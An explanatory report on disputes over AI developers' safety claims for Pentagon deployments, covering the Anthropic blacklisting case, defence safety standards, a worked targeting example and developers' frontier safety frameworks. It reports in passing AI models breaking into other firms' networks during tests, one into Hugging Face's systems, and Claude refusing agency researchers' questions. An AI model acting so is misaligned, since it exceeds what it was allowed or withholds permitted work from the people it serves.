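# Critiques of AI Developers' Safety Claims in Military and Defense Deployments

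## What is the dispute about, and who is in it?

Several companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, now sell their general-purpose AI models to the US Department of Defense and describe the models as safe. Safety engineers and civil-society researchers dispute this, arguing that the companies test mainly for misuse and for catastrophic capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and that these tests don't show whether a model is accurate enough for a military job. The Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

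The disagreement was already plain in the summer of 2025, shortly after the Pentagon signed contracts with all four companies. A reporter asked what anyone had done to check the models for military work, and DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports the answers. An Anthropic official wrote that the company conducts "rigorous safety testing", that it was among the first AI laboratories certified under ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for how an organisation manages AI), and that public leaderboards ranked its Claude models as the hardest to manipulate and the least likely to make things up. The official gave no details of tests with or for the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that military and safety-critical systems have always required an independent assessment of a supplier's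 claims to establish whether a system is fit for use.

Safety engineers ask what task a component is safe for and how often it fails, and Khlaaf's reply rests on that question. A certificate for good management establishes neither. A leaderboard of how often models make things up is more relevant, because making things up is a failure of accuracy. But a ranking only shows which model errs least, and that model may still err too often for a given job. Khlaaf did not say what failure rate she would accept.

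### What the military is buying

A foundation model is a large model that a developer trains on a broad body of data and customers then adapt to many tasks. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis by Harris and Cho for the US Congress's research service, uses "frontier" for the most advanced of these models. Most of those in this dispute are large language models: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Such a model learns from enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next, and further training turns the predictions into useful answers. Nobody has to write a specification for intelligence analysis or any other job, so the models are easy to put to new uses. They are also hard to assess, because the same model can draft an email or propose a target, and where it lacks a fact it may produce a fluent falsehood, called a hallucination.

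Military staff use the models for routine office work, such as making slides and summarising documents, but also for combat. Harris and Cho list intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the reported uses of Claude. The most contested use is in targeting, through the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the defence company Palantir that the Pentagon uses to organise its intelligence. According to a BBC report, republished in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, analysts call up satellite images and drone footage in Maven, and Claude and other language models then process the data for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*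 cites a Washington Post account that Maven, with Claude inside it, also helped to rank targets in the war against Iran that began in February 2026.

All of this is decision support, meaning the software informs or recommends and a person decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Accounts of Claude's role in targeting come largely from unnamed people and do not establish how much any output influenced any strike. Anthropic may not know either. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* recounts that Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he answered that he did not know.

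Khlaaf doubts that the office work is harmless. She told DefenseScoop that administrative outputs feed into larger decisions, so small errors can accumulate and reach intelligence assessments. This is plausible, but she gave no example of it happening.

### Two meanings of "safe"

When AI developers call a model safe, they usually mean that it won't do something terrible or help anyone else do it. The model refuses to help with a biological weapon, even when users try to talk it into helping, and it stays under its operators' control. The large developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies that require stronger safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities of this kind.

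Khlaaf's profession uses the word "safety" differently. System safety is the engineering discipline that identifies the hazards of a system in its setting and reduces their risk to an accepted level. A hazard is any condition that can lead to death, injury or loss. If a model reads a report and returns the wrong map coordinates, a test for misuse would not detect the error, because no one has misused the model and it has shown no dangerous capability. A safety engineer would look for exactly this kind of error. The two meanings can even conflict, because a refusal that counts as a success when the request comes from a terrorist is a malfunction when an officer makes a legitimate request in the middle of an operation.

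Developers sometimes use "safety" in the critics' sense too. In February 2026 Amodei objected to the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons because "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough". A source close to the company described this as a product safety judgment, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. This is an engineering argument that the critics would endorse. But Anthropic applied it to weapons that act without a person, which leaves open whether the same models are reliable enough to recommend targets to a person.

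### From company bans to classified networks

Some of the developers once avoided military work. Google withdrew from Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage, after its engineers protested in 2018 (Axios, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). OpenAI's terms of service prohibited "military and warfare" use until 2024. In 2025 Google dropped a pledge to keep its AI out of surveillance and technologies built mainly to injure people. Anthropic had already said in June 2024 that it was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks.

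The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the four contracts on July 14, 2025, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. They show that the companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes from logistics to warfighting. By December 2025, Pentagon staff also had GenAI.mil, a platform for using commercial models in unclassified work. Grok and ChatGPT became available on it in late summer 2026. One official complained in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) that GenAI.mil could not yet build agents or read an inbox, and that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home.

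In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed all four companies to accept "all lawful purposes" as the only limit on military use, including in weapons development and battlefield operations. Axios' *Exclusive: Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that Anthropic insisted on prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. An administration official replied that both categories had grey areas and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier, or have Claude unexpectedly block one. The department had already written in its January AI strategy, which the University of Oxford quotes, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

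The talks collapsed on February 27. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Defense six months to phase it out, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk". The label allows the department to exclude a supplier's products from its systems and contracts, and the government had normally reserved it for firms tied to hostile countries. The Pentagon made the designation formal in the first week of March. Also on February 27, OpenAI reportedly finalised an agreement for classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", while the company said it had also secured limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. By May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies, but not Anthropic,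 in its classified systems.

### The court case and the replacement of Claude

Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation made under military procurement law (Title 10 of the US Code) in March and struck it down permanently on August 27. She held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record of justification as "slim".

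The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on September 25, voting two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority relied on two episodes from the government's evidence. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had told the department that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it reasonable to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, and did not require malice on Anthropic's part. The dissenting judge would have required it. The majority also gave weight to Anthropic's influence over the model, which it had trained and could in theory update,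 according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The majority in Washington judged reliability mainly by whether Claude and its maker would do as the department asked, and hardly considered how often Claude's answers are wrong. The Pentagon's case overlaps with Khlaaf's. In 2025, after xAI had changed Grok's standing instructions and the chatbot had praised Hitler, she argued that any company able to alter a model's behavior this way has too much control over military systems that contain it. Her argument applies to every commercial supplier, but the Pentagon has used its version against the one that turned down its terms.

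Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition appeared to still be pending in early December 2026.

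Accounts differ on how quickly the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and its chief negotiator with the AI companies, said on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that everything in Maven had moved months earlier. Several people told the BBC that Claude was still in use at the end of September, including in operations against Iran. On October 5 the department said it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael was a little less categorical on television on November 20, answering "Not for sort of war activities" when asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost and so a weak source.

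Michael praised the replacements by telling reporters that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster". He gave no error rates in the remarks that Vincent reports.

### The critics and their charge

Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that openly criticises the large technology companies. Sarah Myers West, who has written with her on safety in military AI, is a co-executive director of the institute. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded it, was one of the Google employees who organised against Project Maven, and in 2022 she became president of the foundation behind the messaging service Signal. All three have long objected to the power of the companies they write about. Their technical arguments do not depend on those objections, but the objections are relevant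 background, as is the commercial interest of Anthropic's spokesman, whose company sells AI models.

Jack Shanahan served 36 years in the US Air Force, retired as a lieutenant general, and was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which later became part of the CDAO. He does not oppose military AI, and he told DefenseScoop that he was all for experiments with the new models. For operational use, though, he wanted confidence based on both the companies' own test results and the government's ability to run tests itself. When the CDAO answered questions about vetting with a phrase about "risk management practices", he thought it had missed an easy chance to talk about testing.

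The strongest version of the critics' charge has three parts. The first is that the developers offer the wrong kind of safety. A model could pass every test for misuse and catastrophic capability and still be unfit to summarise an intelligence report, because those tests do not measure that ability. Critics can therefore argue, without accusing the developers of lying, that the evidence does not support a buyer who hears "safe" and infers "fit for the task".

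Another part of the dispute is about assurance, meaning justified confidence based on evidence that others can check. Most of what the public knows about these models' safety comes from the companies that sell them. Under the 2025 contracts, the same companies also advise the Pentagon on future risks through "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Khlaaf told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest. She also questioned whether the companies were fit for the role, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other firms' networks during tests. The Pentagon said in 2025 that it would assess opportunities and risks as part of the prototyping. That is a fair answer for a prototype, and Khlaaf herself accepts that some experimental contracts may need no prior testing, but it is a weaker answer once the models are used on classified networks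 in wartime. The Pentagon may have secret test results that could justify its own confidence, but outsiders can't check them.

The third claim is that the models are not accurate enough. In a 2025 interview, Khlaaf argued from the evaluation results then public that the four companies' models would probably fall short of the thresholds that defence practice sets for critical uses. This is the boldest of the three claims and the only one that measurement could refute directly. It also goes out of date fastest, because the companies have since replaced those models several times. A lack of independent testing cannot prove it, because an untested model may be accurate. To establish the claim, the critics need a threshold for a particular task and a measured error rate to compare with it, and Khlaaf gave neither in the interview.

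## What must a defense system show before people rely on it?

Defence engineers set a threshold for one system in one use, after working out what could go wrong and how bad it would be. They have no general accuracy score that a language model could pass or fail, and Khlaaf's comparison of the models with defence thresholds depends on this case-by-case work. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, describe a risk threshold as the level of exposure above which someone has to act and below which people may accept the risk. They give the example of MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, which they say defines thresholds for acceptable risk. That is only partly right, because although the standard sorts risks into levels and fixes how much scrutiny each one gets, an official with enough authority may accept even the highest.

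### From a hazard to a signature

The edition in force is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E and amended in 2023. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists that amendment as the most current version. A 2024 briefing for the defence-industry association NDIA mentioned a possible edition F, after a working group counted 62 gaps in edition E.

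The process has eight steps, and engineers often repeat them. The government's program manager and the contractor first write down how they will manage hazards and who may accept the remaining risk. They then look for hazards in the hardware, software, operators and operating environment, and record each one in a log open to both sides. On an armoured vehicle, fuel lines beside a hot exhaust are a hazard. A leaking hose is a cause that could trigger it, and a resulting fire that burns the crew is a mishap in the standard's terms.

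Next the engineers rate how severe the mishap could be. In the 2012 text, a Catastrophic mishap could kill someone, disable a person totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. A Critical one could leave a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. Marginal covers injuries that cause someone to miss at least one day of work, and Negligible covers anything milder. A mishap that could kill one person gets the same Catastrophic rating as one that could kill a hundred.

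The engineers also rate how probable the mishap is, from Frequent down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. They should use measured rates if available and may otherwise use verbal descriptions. Severity and probability together determine the level of risk.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
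| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that can kill never rates as Low. Engineers can stop counting it as a risk only by eliminating it, and training, warnings and protective equipment never count as elimination.

If programs can't remove a hazard, they try to reduce the risk using measures in a fixed order of preference: a design change that makes the mishap rarer or milder, an engineered device that interrupts it, a warning device, and finally signs, procedures and training. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programs are supposed to avoid relying on that last group alone. The guidance gives less detail on which measure suits which level of risk. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) proposes filling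 this gap by drawing on a safety standard for cars.

Once the team has checked that the chosen measures work, an official must accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. Pentagon acquisition rules have traditionally reserved High risks for the military service's top acquisition official and Serious ones for the executive above the program manager, and have let the program manager accept the rest. A user representative must also formally agree to any High or Serious risk. If an accident or a change of mission alters the risk after the system enters service, someone must accept it again.

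"Acceptable" here means that the appropriate official is willing to accept the risk. An auditor can therefore use the standard to show that a program skipped required work, but can't use it alone to show that a risk was too high. Khlaaf and West want that question settled through democratic deliberation. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that technical experts should measure risks and let others decide whether to tolerate them. They aim this argument at the AI companies, but it also bears on the Pentagon's own practice, since the officials who accept the risks belong to the organisation that wants the systems.

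### How software changes the assessment

Engineers can estimate how often a bearing will fail from the record of similar bearings. They can rarely do this for a single software function, so the standard also classifies software into five categories by how much control it has. The category and the severity of the possible mishap determine an index, and a lower index requires more work.

| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
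|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no chance for anyone to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
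| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no one has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing hazardous and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the program must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 it can also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires nothing more once safety engineers have agreed that the software belongs at index 5.

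Much of this is hard to apply to a language model. Its answers depend on billions of numerical settings produced by training, and an engineer who reads the surrounding code learns little about when the model will get a name wrong. Under the standard, a program that leaves some of the work undone must record the software's contribution to risk as High at index 1, Serious at 2, Medium at 3 and Low at 4, and its manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal acceptance of that risk. So a program could field a model that nobody can fully analyse if an official accepts the risk.

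### Autonomous weapons and the 2026 review

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, sets further rules for weapons that can pick their own targets. It requires verification, which checks that the engineers built the system to its specification, and validation, which checks that it does its job in real use. Realistic tests must follow, during development and under operational conditions. Together, these checks and tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing.

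A new autonomous weapon normally needs two senior reviews. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside the original approval. Some weapons, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles, are exempt from senior review but must still be tested.

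The directive doesn't set a required error rate either. It makes the research and engineering chief, now Emil Michael, responsible for overseeing the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". It also doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the 2012 version. The current text calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves the level to be argued case by case.

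On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the update should tighten the definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

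*Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that people still apply the directive to the drone or missile and overlook the software that assigns targets to it. The paper proposes extending the term "autonomous weapon" to such software once it can do the whole job without a person. This would close a gap, but it wouldn't cover Claude's reported work in Maven, where a person still decides. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so the main safeguard for decision support is ordinary system safety.

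### Approval for one design and one use

British defence projects organise the same work around a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The engineers start with one main claim, such as "this missile is safe to store aboard this class of ship", and break it into smaller claims until each is supported by a test, a calculation or a service record. A reviewer can then challenge any step in the argument. Reviewers can easily check in a hazard log whether the team dealt with each danger, but a safety case makes it easier to judge whether that work makes the system as a whole acceptably safe. American practice differs in emphasis, since a US contract can also call for a safety assessment report. Khlaaf and West accuse AI companies of using the term "safety case" for something weaker.

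In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its policy on dependable AI. Teams must manage the particular risks of AI throughout a system's life, within the ministry's existing safety rules. Senior officers are accountable for how their part of the ministry does this. Unlike Directive 3000.09, the policy covers AI that supports decisions as well as AI in weapons.

A safety case is useful only if the people who prepare and check it are willing to doubt that the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's recent safety case was full of errors. He concluded that the people who prepared it had treated it as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. A supplier could make the same assumption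 about a language model used by millions of people every day.

Civil aviation is the clearest example of approval tied to use. The US Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate for a particular design, with limits on things like weight, speed and the kinds of flight allowed. A manufacturer that changes the design needs approval for the change, and an aircraft approved only for crop spraying may not carry fare-paying passengers. Engines have their own type certificates, but someone must still show that an approved engine works in a particular airframe before the aircraft counts as airworthy.

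A foundation model is more like an aircraft's engine than the whole aircraft. A developer might one day certify the model against stated limits, but the military would still have to assess it together with its instructions, its data, its display and the people reading its answers. A model is also harder to certify than an engine, which has a narrow job that its maker can specify. Aviation certification itself may be less reliable than the comparison suggests. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a change to an older design, without fully reassessing a flight-control function to which Boeing had given more authority during development. Two crashes then killed 346 people.

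### What a safety integrity level measures

Discussions of reliable software often cite the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. For a function needed no more than about once a year, each of the four levels corresponds to a range for the probability that the function fails when needed.

| Safety integrity level | Average chance that the function fails when it has to act |
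|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a chemical tank has a valve that should open when the pressure gets too high. At level 2, the valve and its controls fail in at least one in 1,000 but fewer than one in 100 such emergencies. The level rates only that protective function, so it does not mean that the plant gets 99% of its operations right. The engineers chose the level based on how much danger the rest of the plant leaves for the valve to deal with.

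For this reason, the bands are not accuracy requirements for a whole language model. A model that answers 99% of test questions correctly does not reach level 1 or level 2 by doing so, because answering questions is not a safety function and most wrong answers hurt no one. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, build and check the function. It is a mistake for critics to judge a model's benchmark score against these bands, or for salespeople to claim a level based on that score.

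### A language model in a targeting cell

Suppose an army wants a language model to summarise intercepted phone messages for a targeting cell, the staff who propose what to strike. The safety engineers have to assess the whole system, not just the model, so they must specify the model version, the instructions it receives, the translation software that feeds it, the screen that displays the summaries and the people who read them. They also have to write down the use, such as daily English summaries of messages in two named dialects.

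They then list what could go wrong. The model might merge two men with the same name, drop the word "not", leave out a mention of children, or add a street that no message mentions. An enemy who knows about the system could plant messages to mislead it. For example, a message might say that a commander has left a house, but the summary places him there, and the cell proposes the house as a target. The mishap is a strike on the family who live there. Because the strike could kill, its severity is Catastrophic, however good the model is.

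The Department of Defense's standard needs some interpretation here because it defines a mishap as unintentional death, injury or damage, and the officer who orders this strike intends to kill someone. But nobody intends to kill the family, and engineers following the standard are supposed to consider harm to the public. A missed warning is harder to fit into that definition because the enemy does the killing, but a careful team would record that hazard anyway.

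The probability of a mistaken strike depends on much more than the model. In an invented example, the cell receives 200 summaries a day. One in 50 of the summaries with a dangerous location error leads to a proposed strike, which goes ahead unless a checker notices the error. The example illustrates how these factors combine over five years.

| Summaries with a dangerous error | Errors that checkers miss | Mistaken strikes expected in five years | Probability | Risk |
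|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 7.3 | Probable | High |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.73 | Occasional | High |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.07 | Remote | Serious |

Even if 99.9% of a model's summaries are free of dangerous errors and the checkers are very good, the risk here is still Serious. A worse model might pose less danger if it produced a twentieth as many summaries, or if a rule barred strikes based on intercepts alone. The arithmetic also assumes that checkers catch every kind of error equally well, but they may be more likely to miss fluent errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, testers would need to check about 3,000 representative summaries and find no dangerous errors.

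An army might object that tired human linguists also make mistakes, and that without the model nobody would read most of the messages. Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a threshold, arguing that AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They are right that performing as well as a linguist wouldn't make the risk of a mistaken strike small. But an official deciding whether to accept that risk has to consider what would happen without the model. The standard allows for this, because it seeks acceptable risk within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost.

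For the control category, a supplier would probably argue for category 4, Influential, because people make the decisions. But category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for Marginal and Negligible mishaps. Information that could lead to a death is "safety-critical" and points to category 3, which assumes several independent safeguards. The cell lacks these if it confirms the summary with a second report that the same model wrote. No category quite describes safety-critical advice without such safeguards, and a cautious engineer would treat it as category 2. With Catastrophic severity, category 4 gives index 3, category 3 gives index 2 and category 2 gives index 1. The choice of category therefore determines whether the program has to examine the design and the code or can stop at requirements, architecture and tests.

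To reduce the risk, the team could have simple search software, rather than the model, copy locations from the original message. It could also block any summary that contains a place name or number absent from the source, or put the source sentence next to each claim. A notice telling staff to verify everything comes last in the order of preference, and it should not be the only protection against a hazard that can kill. Only the block resembles a safety function in the IEC 61508 sense. If one summary in 100 were dangerous, the block would have to act about twice a day. That is far too often for the four bands above, so engineers would rate it by dangerous failures per hour.

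The team then tests the whole arrangement on real messages in both dialects, planting errors to see how many the staff catch. A senior official accepts or refuses the remaining risk. If the developer replaces the model a few months later, the team has to reassess the arrangement. The White House memorandum would help, because it directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

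### Where the rules stop

MIL-STD-882E applies to a supplier only when a contract invokes it. It has no exemption for commercial products, and its definition of software includes off-the-shelf products. Office tools mostly fall into category 5, which is sensible for a program that formats slides. That classification becomes a problem when staff paste the tool's output into a targeting brief, because no one may have reassessed the tool for that use.

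Prototypes and research can also avoid the usual requirements. The Pentagon often buys prototypes under agreements exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, as it did from the four AI companies in 2025, and much research never becomes part of a formal program. Looser rules suit an experiment that can't hurt anyone. But the standard's requirements depend on exposure to risk, so where it applies, someone must accept the risks of tests and demonstrations too. It is not publicly clear how far the Pentagon has applied the standard to the language models in Maven. Bondar and Mande report that Maven became a formal program of record in March 2026, which should make it easier to identify who is responsible for applying it.

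Other rules cover some of these systems. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, an instruction in force since September 8 treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The instruction applies to programmers and does not cover analysts who use AI-generated summaries. The June memorandum is broader, requiring testing and reliability for AI across the national security agencies. It defines reliability much as a safety engineer would, as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". It also revoked the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance, which had required realistic testing for certain high-impact uses of AI, whether or not they involved weapons. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had until October 3 to submit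 standard test methods, and they need not publish all of them.

Officials can also relax the rules that apply. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it allows interim approvals where tests indicate low or manageable risk and directs commanders to weigh the danger of delay. Much of it is consistent with good safety practice. For example, it bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and the same use unless a material change creates new risk, so approval stays tied to a specific use. Its demand for speed is riskier now that the Pentagon has cut its operational test office.

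No public count seems to exist of how often the Pentagon waives these requirements, or of how many programs reach the signature with the analysis unfinished. The Nimrod and the 737 MAX show that established safety regimes can fail badly, but two cases can't show how often they do. Critics who hold AI companies to defence standards are comparing them with what the rules require, and many existing weapons programs might fall short of those requirements too.

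## What do developers' safety frameworks cover, and which military dangers do they leave out?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote their safety frameworks for disasters far larger than almost any single military error. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The Pentagon's system safety standard rates even a single death as Catastrophic, its highest severity category, so a deadly mistaken strike on one house would qualify but fall well short of OpenAI's threshold.

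Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar focus and gives existential threats as an example of catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks and, since April, some that are only "significant". xAI also has a framework, one of twelve such policies listed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

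OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, earlier than the other two. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It does not appear to have published the new version yet.

### How a capability threshold works

Under a safety framework, the developer names a dangerous ability, describes the level at which it would become a serious threat, and tests new models for it. At OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry, for example, a model gives someone with only basic training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021. At the Critical level, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer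 adds safeguards such as request filters, user monitoring, and better protection against theft of the model.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers tracked | Help with chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily; automated research | Help with biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; AI research and loss of control |
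| What a crossing triggers | Stronger safeguards, and an analysis in a public Risk Report | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk, with a safety case at the higher levels |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, after advice from an internal safety group | Google, through its internal governance |

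These thresholds can change what a company does. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Under its framework, OpenAI should halt development at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Later that month, Free Press Journal reported that many Astra-related research jobs remained on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI said it had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The framework was probably not the only reason for these decisions, because in July another OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

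Anthropic has promised less since February 2026, when it separated the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to carrying out the industry-wide measures on its own. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, concludes that being honest about such limits is better than making commitments a company won't follow.

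All three developers judge their own models. OpenAI's internal safety group cannot block a release, although the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. The Pentagon also decides whether to accept its own risks, but its standard gives a user representative a say over the more serious ones. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives its customers that role.

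### What "below the threshold" establishes

When a developer reports that a model is below a threshold, it claims that the model lacks a particular dangerous ability. Google DeepMind deems a model that reaches none of its capability levels to pose "an acceptable level of risk for further development and deployment". This means only that the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to the scenarios on Google's list, though a military buyer could misread it as a judgment about the buyer's own use. For misuse, Google's list concerns harm by "threat actors", which would not normally include an analyst doing authorised work.

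A model can even pass a framework's tests because it lacks ability. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracks. This reasoning is sound for biological weapons, since a model that gets the laboratory work wrong can't help much in making one. But the same model may also mistranslate an intercepted phone message. To the extent that a model's abilities improve together, a model that crosses the threshold may well translate more accurately than one that stays below it.

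OpenAI's rules for choosing which dangers to track would exclude most battlefield errors. The danger must be plausible, measurable and severe. It must also be "net new", meaning that the same outcome was not possible with the tools of 2021, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Armies hit the wrong targets by mistake long before 2021, so a mistaken strike is not net new, and it is also too small to count as severe. A misread warning that started a war could be severe enough, but none of OpenAI's tracked categories covers it.

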